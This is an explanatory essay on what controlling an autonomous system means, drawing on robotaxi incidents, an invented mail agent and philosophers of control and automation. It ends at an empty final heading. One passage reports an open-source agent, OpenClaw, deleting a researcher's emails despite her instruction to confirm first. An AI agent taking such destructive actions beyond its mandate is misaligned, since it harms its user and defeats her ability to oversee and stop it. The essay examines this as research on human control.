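# What it means to control an autonomous system, and how delegated control differs from mere control

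## Why is it unclear who controls an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a command at each step. Examples include driverless taxis and software agents that answer people's mail. A person who uses one usually thinks she controls it. Whether she does depends on what "control" means, because when the machine chooses the actions, she can have control in one sense and lack it in another. An engineer may mean a loop of measurement and correction, a court may mean legal charge of a vehicle, and a philosopher may mean whatever a person needs in order to be answerable for what happened.

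### One trip, three ways

Suppose a woman drives herself to the airport. She decides when to leave and which road to take, chooses when to overtake, and makes the small corrections that keep the car in its lane. The field's engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving into strategic effort (whether, when and where to go), tactical effort (manoeuvring in traffic) and operational effort (split-second reactions), and she does all three.

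When a chauffeur drives her, she gives up most choices about lanes and speed. She still chooses the destination, and she can tell him to slow down, stop at a pharmacy or wait for her. He may do useful things she never asked for, such as reminding her of the suitcase in the boot, and he may refuse to run a red light. It would be odd to say she has no control over where she is going just because she doesn't control his arms.

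A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses from a fixed set of instructions. According to *In-car features*, a help page from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, she can tap a button to start the ride, choose the music and temperature, call support staff, or ask the car to pull over. "All other controls are off-limits." Waymo's rider rules bar passengers from the driver's seat, the steering wheel and the pedals. Riders can also change the destination or add stops, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

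In principle, this is close to the control that the chauffeur's passenger has. The difference shows when something happens that the available options don't cover. Jacobs, in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage*, recounts how Di Jin, a Bay Area businessman, pressed the trunk button at San Jose airport and watched the car leave with his suitcase still inside. Support staff told him that the car was on its way to a depot and could not come back. A more common problem is passengers falling asleep. A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, but remote staff can only talk through the speakers and, if the passenger doesn't respond, call 911. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3 per cent of them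 required a trip to hospital.

In a more frightening case in May 2026, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée to San Francisco accelerated to highway speed down a construction lane. "You can't jump into the seat. No one was picking up," he recalls in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. A pull-over button is a weak remedy here because it sends a request to the car's own software to find a safe place to stop, and that software had just misread the road. Human drivers misread construction zones too, and a passenger in the back seat can't reach a chauffeur's brake either, but she can shout at him to stop and he will understand her.

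### Goals and loops

A feedback loop has a goal, a step that senses the state of the world, a step that decides what to do about any gap between that state and the goal, and an action. The action changes the world, the sensor detects the change, and the cycle repeats. A home thermostat is the standard simple example. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) places it among the early devices that keep a quantity within limits set by a person. If someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the thermostat turns the heating on and then turns it off when the room reaches 20. That person controls the room's temperature without touching the boiler.

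Driving consists of several such loops, one inside another. The fastest keeps the car in its lane, a slower one gets it past a parked van, and the slowest gets it to the airport. A driver closes all of them herself, while a chauffeur's passenger closes only the slowest, by noticing that the car is heading the wrong way and telling the chauffeur, who turns round. A robotaxi rider can close the same loop through an app while she is awake. Who controls the car therefore depends on which loop is meant, and even within one loop, one party may set the goal while another senses and corrects.

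SAE International's standard for driving automation avoids the word "control" because a phrase such as "the driver does not have control" may wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority. It instead describes who performs which part of the driving. The standard defines a passenger as a user with no role in operating the vehicle, and it does not count choosing the destination as part of operating. Oddly, under these definitions a robotaxi rider has no role in operating the car, even though it would not be on that road without her.

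### From operating machines to supervising them

Factory and cockpit workers went through this change long before robotaxis. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how people controlled the steam engine directly, working its valves and switches by hand. Industrial robots of the mid-twentieth century ran sequences that engineers had written beforehand, while operators watched. By the 1980s, sensors and microprocessors let machines adjust to their surroundings within fixed rules. In this century, engineers began to build systems that derive their decisions from data, often in ways that people find hard to follow.

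Research on the human side took a similar course. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the whole loop with the human operator inside it, and then turned to computers that help operators make decisions and carry them out. Sheridan calls the resulting arrangement *supervisory control*: people program a computer from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the loop with the task. The supervisor still plans, gives instructions, watches, works out what has gone wrong and steps in. Barshi, writing about automation that surprises its users, describes the change as a move from being *in* the loop, with direct control of the machine, to being *on* the loop, supervising it and ready to intervene. Engineers have also divided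 this shift into levels of automation.

Slade fits neither description well. He could see what was happening, and he had no way to take over.

### Automation and two kinds of autonomy

Automation, in the dictionary sense that SAE International adopts, is the use of mechanical or electronic devices to replace human labour, so even a thermostat qualifies. *Machine autonomy* is a system's capacity to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step commands, and it comes in degrees. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler builds on the work of Margaret Boden, who asks how far a system's inner workings have been shaped by its own past experience, how far they arise from within instead of from an outside design, and how far the system can examine and change them. A thermostat scores near zero on all three. A program that learns scores higher on the first, but may still have nothing like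 a plan of its own for its existence. Wheeler separates full autonomy, which would include such a plan, from a milder kind found in any system to which people cede a good deal of control in some domain, such as a self-driving car.

*Personal autonomy* is a person's capacity to govern their life by values and reasons they endorse. A patient exercises it by making an informed, uncoerced decision about treatment. When Slade said of his ride that "you lost your autonomy in the car", he meant something like personal autonomy, his power to decide what happened to him. The car itself had a great deal of machine autonomy. But machine autonomy can also increase personal autonomy. A blind woman who can ride to work alone in a self-driving car has more say over her own days.

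Writers do not use the word "autonomous" consistently. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, complains that people use "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving" and "driverless" interchangeably. SAE International has dropped "autonomous", partly because many such cars depend on outside communication, and partly because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas these cars run on algorithms and obey users' commands. Liu and Xu keep the word but reserve it for AI-driven systems that perform tasks independently in particular settings, and they use "automation" for systems that follow fixed rules to predictable results. A robotaxi that learned to drive from data is therefore automated in SAE's terms and autonomous in Liu and Xu's, even though they would describe the car's behavior the same way.

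### Who else has a hand in it

The rider is the *user*, or *principal*: the person for whom the system acts and who assigns its task. The *operator* is the person or firm that runs the system, keeps it in service and can withdraw it. The *developer* designs and builds it. Someone who drives an ordinary car is its user and its operator at once. In a robotaxi the rider is only the user, and Waymo is both operator and developer. (Other authors divide things up differently. For SAE International the remote staff are "users" too, and in Sheridan's field the operator is the worker at the controls.)

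The operator's part is easy to overlook because riders cannot see it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer questions from the driving software, which may use or reject their advice, and they do not watch the cars continuously. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that argues for federal rules, gives reasons to doubt that advice and control are so easy to separate. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Federal investigators also found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software was free to ignore that information, but the assistant still affected what the car did. One incident does not show how much of the driving depends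 on remote staff, and outsiders cannot work it out because all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

Public authorities also set limits. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After that, Waymo riders in the state could not get a freeway route, even by asking for one.

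With so many parties involved, people often ask who was in control because they want to know whom to hold accountable. *Responsibility*, in its moral sense, is a relation to an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting, while *accountability* is being liable to be called on to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Jin's suitcase shows how the two can differ. The employees may not have done anything blameworthy when the car left the airport, but the company still had to answer his complaint, and it waived the shipping fee after first declining to pay it.

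### Ana's mail agent

Cars are a special case in some respects, because they move along public roads and a passenger can at least look out of the window. An invented example with neither feature is a software agent that handles 200 messages a day for a user named Ana. It sorts them, replies, books meetings and declines minor requests. It may spend up to 100 euros, and it must not disclose her unpublished work. Together these terms are its *mandate*, meaning the task, discretion and limits that a user gives to a system.

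Ana could ask to approve every reply, but at a minute per message that would take her three hours and twenty minutes a day, and she would have delegated very little. If she approves nothing, the agent has to decide what counts as a minor request, and she will never see many of its decisions.

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reproduces, and she ran to the computer it was running on. By her account, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) summarises, the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, a step in which software shortens an agent's record of its work to make room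 for more.

Yue eventually stopped the agent, but anyone else who reached that computer first could have done the same. That is *mere control*, the power to make a system do or stop something, with or without authority. Users generally want more than this, and they might want at least three other things. *Direct control* is steering a system's behaviour step by step, so that each action follows a command. *Delegated control* is control of an outcome through a system that has been given a task, discretion and limits, and that the user can instruct, check and recall. *Autonomy-respectful delegation* is delegation that the user understands, endorses and can revise, and in which she still makes the decisions that matter to her. Suppose the agent turns down an invitation for Ana to speak at her old school and files it under minor requests. She may have had delegated control throughout, since she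 could have checked the folder and changed the instruction. But if she would have cared about that invitation, the agent made a decision she would have wanted to make herself.

These three terms are not standard. Sheridan's supervisory control overlaps with delegated control, but it describes how people and computers divide the work and does not specify who has the right to give orders. Liu and Xu prefer "meaningful human control", which roughly requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a suitably placed person, though they concede that the term has no universally accepted definition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, whom SAE International quotes, asks anyone who uses the word "control" to first describe the system they mean. That description should cover the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs as far as a human designer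 determines them, and the authority of the people or computers involved where the designer does not.

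## When does a person control a system at all?

Smith asks for a description of the system. Ana could describe her mail agent by saying what it reads, what it may spend and what it must not disclose, but she would still have to say what relation between them counts as control. Philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to define that relation. Their definitions are easier to follow once it is clear why control can't be defined as causing what the agent does, being able to predict it, or having a switch to turn it off.

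### Influence, prediction and the off switch

Suppose Ana tells the agent to be brief, and it answers a grieving colleague in four words. Her instruction caused that reply, but she didn't want it and had no chance to prevent it. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) separates causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but he can't correct its course after firing. A drone pilot can correct the drone's course, and Dennett attributes this to feedback, the current information about what each joystick push has done. An email is like the shell, because it can't be corrected once it is sent. Ana's instructions are more like joystick pushes, provided she sees their results.

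A person can cause exactly what he intended without controlling it. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. He gets the result he intended, but has no prospect of repeating it if the next pitch is an inch higher or a mile an hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often someone succeeds across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. A darts player who aims at the bullseye 100 times and hits it 11 times has a success rate of 0.11. If 46 of his darts land within an inch of it and 82 within five inches, he has much more control at those coarser levels. If Ana told her agent to keep her Fridays free, one free Friday would be weak evidence that she controls it. Getting 95 out of 100, including those in conference season, would be strong evidence, but only of control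 over her Fridays. Shepherd doubts that talk of a person's "total control" refers to anything precise.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives another test that is stricter than causation. An intention controls an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted on it in other, similar circumstances. The paper is about how people and AI systems control their own actions, but the test also applies to Ana and her agent. The four-word reply fails the test, because the colleague would have received the same four words whether or not Ana wanted to be curt with the bereaved.

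Being able to predict what a system will do doesn't give a person control over it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that everyone can count on the sun rising but nobody controls it, since it will rise whatever anyone does. If Ana's agent came with an unalterable rule to decline every invitation from a school, she could predict those refusals perfectly but couldn't change them. Control also doesn't require much prediction. The owner of a thermostat can control the temperature without knowing when the boiler will next come on, and Ana can make sure that her dentist gets a reply without guessing its wording.

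An off switch gives some power to whoever holds it, and one on her phone would have helped Summer Yue. But it lets the holder choose only whether the system runs. Stopping the agent does not help Ana if she wants it to accept the school's invitation, and it cannot bring back messages already sent. Stopping can also be dangerous. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, repeats the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that follows every spoken order and so halts in the middle of a highway when someone inside tells it to stop.

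### Driving, guiding and having alternatives

Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) defines control in a way that explains what the off switch lacks. He proposes that one thing controls another if it can drive the other into whichever of its normal states it wants the other to be in. It lacks control to the extent that it can't bring about a state that it wants and the other is capable of. Ana's agent can accept, decline, book, pay, ask and wait, and she controls it to the extent that she can get it to do any of these when she wants. On this definition the controller must also have wants, or something like them, so a flood that pushes a car off the road doesn't control the car.

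Dennett's definition is too broad in one respect. Ana never saw the invitation that her agent filed under minor requests. She could have had it accepted if she had wanted to, so by his definition she controlled what the agent did with it, even though nothing prompted her to want anything. That ability is little help to someone who doesn't know when to use it. The feedback in Dennett's later drone example provides that knowledge.

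In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen in their bodies. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. This serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the body guides it, not the person. For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement that the person guides, and guidance does not require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never intervenes. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

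Most of Ana's control, if she has any, is of the coasting kind, since she leaves nearly all of the 200 messages alone. At eleven in the morning, with the folder open in front of her, she is like the driver, ready to intervene. At three in the morning, when the agent answers a publisher in another time zone, she isn't ready to intervene, and the reply is closer to a widening pupil. She could still be called prepared in a looser sense, because she will look at breakfast. Whether that is enough depends on what she can still fix then. She can move a meeting, but if the agent has sent the publisher her unpublished work, she can't undo the disclosure.

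John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), divide control further. They describe a learner, Sally, in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and the instructor lets her. Had she shown any sign of going another way, he would have taken over and turned the car to the right himself. Sally has *guidance control*, because she does in fact steer the car. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to make it go one way or another. (Guidance control, in their full account, also requires that the person act from a mechanism of her own that responds to reasons.)

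Ana could easily be in Sally's position. Suppose she tells her agent to refuse an invitation from a gambling company, and it refuses because she said so. Unknown to her, the agent's provider has installed a filter that would have made it refuse anyway. Ana guided the refusal, but she could not have made the agent accept.

Fischer and Ravizza drew the distinction to address an old dispute about free will. In *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, a reply to Peter van Inwagen, Fischer agrees that there is a very potent argument that determinism rules out control over genuinely open alternatives. He doesn't think moral responsibility needs such alternatives, so guidance control is enough. He may well be right about blame. If refusing the gambling company was wrong, Ana can hardly excuse herself by pointing to a filter that never operated. But a user who wants to know whether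 she can get her own way is asking about regulative control, so the filter matters a great deal to her.

### Control in degrees and in shares

Nyholm thinks control varies along more than one dimension. It can be more or less direct. People can raise an arm just by deciding to, but they can only improve their mood indirectly, for example by putting on some jazz or going for a run. Control can also be more or less robust, meaning it holds in a wider or narrower range of circumstances. A skilled driver keeps control of her car in bad weather and when she is tired, while a weaker driver may manage only on a clear day. Robustness is close to what Shepherd measures with his success rate. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was not robust, since by her account it was lost during context compaction.

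Nyholm then lists five aspects that he finds in the literature:

- whether the thing aligns with, or tracks, the person's values, wishes or instructions
- how far the person understands it
- whether the person can monitor it
- whether the person can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily
- whether the person can change, update or stop it

Someone who had all five aspects fully, in every circumstance, would have maximum control. Hardly anyone has that over anything complicated, and Nyholm notes that different people may hold different aspects. Control of Ana's agent is divided in this way. The agent mostly does what she wants, and she can read its folders, correct a reply if she catches it before it goes out, and withdraw its access to her mail. But she doesn't understand why it counted a speaking invitation as a minor request. The developer's engineers understand more about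 how it works, though perhaps not why it made that particular choice, since large neural networks are hard to interpret even for specialists. The provider may be able to see error rates across all its customers, which Ana can't, and can replace the underlying model overnight. If it does, the agent may treat different messages as "minor" the next morning, although Ana changed nothing.

tsvibt (2022), in a forum post about control, describes how one party can control a thing by controlling how another party controls it, and calls this transmission. Ana controls her inbox this way, by controlling how the agent handles it. The provider's engineers add to her control if the provider follows her settings faithfully, and reduce it when they change how the agent behaves without telling her. Control over the agent is therefore not a fixed quantity that she and the provider divide between them. Nyholm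 worries about cases in which many people each have a small share of control, nobody has much, and they don't belong to any well-run organisation with a clear division of duties. In such cases, five people can each hold one aspect of control while the agent does something that none of them would have chosen.

One weakness of the list is that Nyholm gives no way to weigh the aspects against one another. A user who understands nothing about her agent but can stop it at any moment has a different kind of control from an engineer who understands it well but has no access to it. The list can be used to tell how their positions differ, but not which of them has more control. There may be no general answer, and what matters may depend on what the person is trying to achieve.

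### Controlling the agent and controlling what one cares about

Chin and colleagues start from this last thought. They observe that most writing on the loss of control to AI is about people being unable to constrain the AI itself. They think people care more about whether they can still get what they need, and they give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. By their definition, someone is in control if they can set goals and reliably reach them, provided the goals are plausibly within reach and would not come about anyway. They call whoever sets the goal the *entity* and whatever the entity uses to reach it the *system*. Ana is an entity, and her system consists of the agent, her calendar and her own habit of looking through the folders.

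On this account, control has four requirements. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them, because some will fail and others will stop being worth pursuing. The system must have a working feedback loop, called a control loop. It must also have *requisite variety*, which means enough capacity to deal with any obstacles in its environment. Finally, the goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. Yue's inbox failed to meet at least two of these requirements. After OpenClaw lost her instruction, it was no longer working toward her goal, and she had no way to intervene from her phone.

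A delivery company can control its deliveries indirectly, by setting routes and schedules and perhaps promising a bonus for reaching a target. It doesn't steer the trucks or tell the drivers how to lift a parcel. If the parcels arrive on time, the company is in control of its deliveries, and the drivers are in control of their driving. Chin and colleagues express this with a function that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if *s* can be relied on to achieve *g*. An entity is in control of *g* if it has available some *s* for which the function returns "yes". It may have such a system for one goal but not for another, even when the second is part of the first. Ana can thus be in control of whether her friends hear from her within two days but not of how the message is worded.

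A person can control a device but not what she cares about, or the reverse. Suppose Ana's correspondents acquire agents of their own and send her five times as much mail. Her own agent still obeys her perfectly, but she can no longer find the letters she wants to read. Chin and colleagues mention courts facing large amounts of AI-generated evidence and journals facing fake submissions, where people lose some control although no AI has gained any. Conversely, if Ana's agent broke down on a day when all she cared about was a dinner with her brother, she could still ring him.

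Chin and colleagues deliberately leave it to the person setting the goal, and to the context, to decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". The drawback is that two people could agree on every fact about Ana's inbox and still disagree about whether she is in control of it, because one would accept losing an occasional invitation and the other wouldn't. The formal version of the definition has another problem. It says an entity is in control without qualification if it only ever sets goals for which it has a reliable system, so someone who gradually stops wanting anything her software can't deliver would qualify. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as a loss of control, but that doesn't cover a person who could still set a more ambitious goal and has simply stopped thinking of it.

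### Six kinds of message and three replies

A mathematical result supports the requirement of variety. The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who framed it in terms of counting possibilities, published it as the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Chin and colleagues explain the general idea with a heating system that has to cope with blizzards as well as mild weather and check the temperature more than once a year.

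In this example, Ana's agent might receive six kinds of message, and it can only accept, decline or ask for details. Each letter in the table stands for an outcome, and *a* is the one Ana wants.

| Kind of message | Accept | Decline | Ask for details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d |
| 2 | c | a | e |
| 3 | d | f | a |
| 4 | b | d | c |
| 5 | e | b | f |
| 6 | f | e | b |

The example assumes that the agent can tell which kind of message has arrived before it replies, and that it always gives the same reply to the same kind. It also assumes that the same reply to two different kinds of message always leads to different endings, so no letter occurs twice in a column.

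The agent can bring kinds 1, 2 and 3 to *a* by accepting, declining and asking, in that order. The best it can do for kinds 4, 5 and 6 is to bring them all to *b*. Rearranging the letters would not help, because each of the three columns can contain *a* only once, so at most three of the six kinds of message can end in *a*. The smallest possible number of distinct endings is therefore six divided by three, or two. To hold the result to one ending, the agent would need at least six replies. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the variety in the result is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, which here is log₂6 − log₂3 = 1 bit.

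The law depends heavily on the assumption about columns, which often fails in real inboxes. A polite refusal may have the same effect on a dozen different salesmen, so one reply will do for all of them. The off switch is an extreme case because it makes every kind of message end in silence. That single response is enough to limit the endings to one, though seldom the one Ana wants. The law also leaves out how often each kind of message arrives and how bad each ending is. If kinds 4 to 6 turn up once a year and *b* is a slightly late answer, Ana has little reason to care.

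Where Ana does care, she can try to reduce the kinds of message that reach the agent, for example by blocking unknown senders, or she can give it more replies. Letting it pass a message on to her is especially useful, because she can then do anything about it that she could have done herself, though this takes a minute of her day. Giving the agent wider discretion takes none of her time but has a disadvantage that Chin and colleagues discuss. They distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation, and only the latter counts towards the law. Rules that keep an agent in line with its user's goals usually narrow what it will do. The ban on disclosing Ana's unpublished work is sensible, but it prevents the agent from properly answering some of her co-authors' questions. If she lifts the ban, the agent can answer them, but it can also make a mistake that she would never have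 allowed.

### What an account of control must contain

Any adequate account of control must include a person or group that wants things to turn out a certain way. Otherwise, the flood would count as controlling the car. That wish must affect the outcome, and it must still do so when circumstances change a little, or Frankie's home run would count as control. Someone, or something acting for them, must find out what is happening while there is still time to respond. The available responses must also be varied enough to handle the problems likely to arise.

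Beyond that, the accounts differ. Dennett's definition requires that the controller be able to bring about a range of states, while Fischer and Ravizza allow a kind of control to someone who could have got only one result. The accounts also disagree, though seldom openly, about whether control has to continue until the end. On Shepherd's account, a dart player controls where the dart lands even though the dart, like Dennett's shell, can't be steered in flight. The player's record over 100 throws measures the degree of control. If Shepherd is right, a long record of good results under varied conditions could give Ana control over messages she never watches. On Frankfurt's view, she would also have to be ready to step in.

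Accounts of control also differ on whether it depends on understanding. Nyholm holds that understanding is one aspect of control, so on his view a man who knows nothing about boilers has less control over his heating than an engineer does. On Dennett's definition, they have equal control as long as both can set the dial. Chin and colleagues require a good model of the environment, but it has to be located wherever the system makes its decisions, which need not be in the user's head.

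None of these definitions depends on permission. A thief with Ana's password could give the agent goals, read its folders, correct its replies and get what he wanted from it, so he would control it under all of them.

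## Does handing a task to a machine reduce the user's control?

People often buy mail agents because their mail has become unmanageable and they want more control over it. But suppose Ana has always answered her own mail and installs the agent tomorrow. It will write most of her replies, and she will see only some of them, so it seems obvious that she will have less control over her mail than before.

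### Ten levels, from human to computer

The idea that automation comes at the price of control owes much to a report about undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate such vehicles from a distance, and how the operator's work changes as the computer does more of it. Their scale of ten levels later became a general guide to automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints a widely used version, which comes to this:

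| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Presents all the options |
| 3 | Presents a few of them |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
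| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

If Ana approves every reply before it goes out, her agent is at level 5. If it holds each reply for ten minutes so that she can cancel it, it is at level 6, and if it sends the replies and gives her a report every evening, it is at level 7. She does less at each higher level, so she seems to have less control.

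That is true of direct control by definition, but the scale mixes direct control with other things. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human finds out about the computer's work. At level 10 the computer also ignores the human, which is separate from how much work it does. An agent could answer all 200 of Ana's messages unaided and still obey her whenever she interrupted, but no row of the table describes that agent.

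Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. That same year, he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These stages can be used to describe Ana's agent, which reads and sorts her mail without her but asks before it sends anything. Shneiderman thinks the basic mistake remains in this refinement and in SAE International's levels of driving automation. That is a little unfair to SAE, at least for the 2021 edition of its standard, which avoids the word "control".

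### Two scales instead of one

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks designers went wrong by treating human control and computer automation as opposite ends of one line. He gives each its own axis, so that a device can be high on both. One of his examples is the phone camera, which sets the aperture and focus by itself and compensates for shaking hands. The user still sees the picture before she takes it, chooses the frame and the moment, and can tap the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

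Not everything should be high on both axes. An airbag has to work without human control, because nobody could react in time. People who ride bicycles or play the piano mostly want to do it themselves. Shneiderman also thinks people can have too much control, and he approves of ignition locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the scheme and calls the two kinds of failure over-automation and over-control.

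Shneiderman compares four designs for a device that gives morphine to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control by the patient. A more automated pump chooses doses based on the time of day and body sensors, though the sensors can't measure the patient's pain. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger and adds software that adjusts doses to the patient and the disease, and a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

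He counts this last design as high in human control, but some of that control belongs to the hospital. A patient who squeezes the trigger and gets nothing may be glad of the protection or may feel overruled. The "human control" axis doesn't separate her control from the staff's. For Ana's mail agent, the same axis would combine her control with the provider's.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates better why the two axes need separating. One of its automatic systems, MCAS, relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the air. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and the pilots had no training in overriding it. He classifies the crashes as cases of excessive automation. But describing MCAS in the manual and training pilots to override it would have given them more control without making the system any less automatic.

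Even so, the phone's owner has given up setting the aperture, and she will notice the loss if she wants a blurred background and the camera keeps producing a sharp one. Automation and control can both be high in Shneiderman's scheme because he measures automation by the jobs the machine does and control, roughly, by the results the person can get. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, control means doing the jobs, so both schemes can be right about the same camera. Shneiderman also concedes that researchers have yet to develop objective measures of control and autonomy, so rating either as "high" is a matter of judgement.

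### Five roles for the user

A more recent scheme starts from what the user does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine someone who asks an agent for a research report, and they give that person one of five roles:

- An *operator* plans the work herself, and the agent helps when she calls on it. It may suggest a search but doesn't run it without her approval.
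- A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent, edits what it writes and can take over any part of it.
- A *consultant* can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to do something that requires her permission.
- An *observer* can read a log of what the agent is doing and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

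The agent has the same model and tools in all five cases. Feng and colleagues argue from this that a developer can choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its abilities. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic may run unattended all day. So if Ana can't edit a reply before it goes out, the reason may be the developer's decision rather than the agent's ability.

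They separate autonomy from ability but not from control. By their definition, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and at the highest level it "does not require, and comes with no means for, user involvement". Those are two different properties, since a chauffeur can drive without his passenger's help and still take her instructions.

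The test they propose for agents shows why this matters. The evaluator first runs the agent alone, and adds help from a user only if it fails. An agent that reaches the required score without help gets the highest rating. But this measures how much help an agent needs. An agent that could finish everything alone but obeys every instruction would get the same rating as one whose user can only watch. The rating also seems to depend on ability after all, since a more capable agent will need less help.

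A role also does not guarantee that the user can do much with it. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading has the right to stop the agent but almost never does. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and leave open how to prevent it. They also accept that a user's involvement can make the result worse, for example when the material is too complicated for her to follow.

### Control without controlling

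In *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), the philosophers Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio question the ideal behind the trade-off, which is that people control something best when they consciously steer it themselves. They begin with the human body. A beginner at tennis has to look at the racket to get the ball back over the net, but a good player doesn't, because she has handed that part to processes she isn't aware of. She pays less attention to her swing because she has become better at it. People type their PINs in the same way.

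They conclude that control is a capacity, distinct from *controlling*, which is the activity of watching and steering. A guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while thieves rob it from underneath is controlling but has no control. Conversely, a healthy adult has control over her steps on a pavement without thinking about them.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio then apply this to machines. In their university department, the corridor lights come on when someone walks in. Nobody flips a switch any more, but they say that the staff have only outsourced the activity of controlling the lights and still have control over them. Their weaker claim is that outsourcing the activity need not reduce control. Their stronger claim is that it may increase control, since the sensors make up for lazy or forgetful people who leave the lights on, so the department can manage its energy use better than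 before.

Both claims hold only if the staff keep overall control of the system. The department may have enough control over its lights if it chose them at a meeting and could reverse the decision at another one. If the university's administrators installed the lights and the department has no say, it doesn't control them, however well they work. Controlling military drones requires more. A political leader who approves drones that nobody can shut down may be responsible for what they do, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio deny that she still controls them.

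Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio anticipate the objection that a person knows her own body in a way she can't know a machine. They reply that bodies malfunction too and that people often don't know why they act as they do. They cite experiments in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, without realising that the words had affected them. Other researchers have had trouble repeating such results, and Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that this part of their case holds only if the findings are sound.

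The comparison has a weakness that doesn't depend on those experiments. They quote Gilbert Ryle's example of a mountaineer who crosses icy rocks in the dark and thinks about every step. She walks on pavements without thinking, but she can go back to walking carefully as soon as the ground gets dangerous, because the skill was always hers. Elliot Slade had no way to take control of his robotaxi. People can usually return to direct control of an automatic habit, but they can do this with a machine only if somebody built in a way to do it.

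The stronger claim also changes what is being controlled. The department now controls its energy bill better, but a lecturer who wants the corridor dark for a slide show can no longer just flip the switch, so she has less control over the light at that moment. If she was outvoted at the meeting, the department has control and she has very little. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio speak of what "we" control, which obscures the fact that a single user like Ana has no vote at the company that makes her agent.

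The biggest problem is that the argument depends heavily on the condition that the staff keep overall control of the system. If they do, it follows almost trivially that they haven't lost control by delegating. It is harder to say what they need in order to keep it, and Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that exact criteria are difficult to establish. Their argument does succeed against anyone who thinks that a lack of constant, conscious steering is enough to show a lack of control, but it doesn't show that Ana controls her own agent.

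### The control paradox

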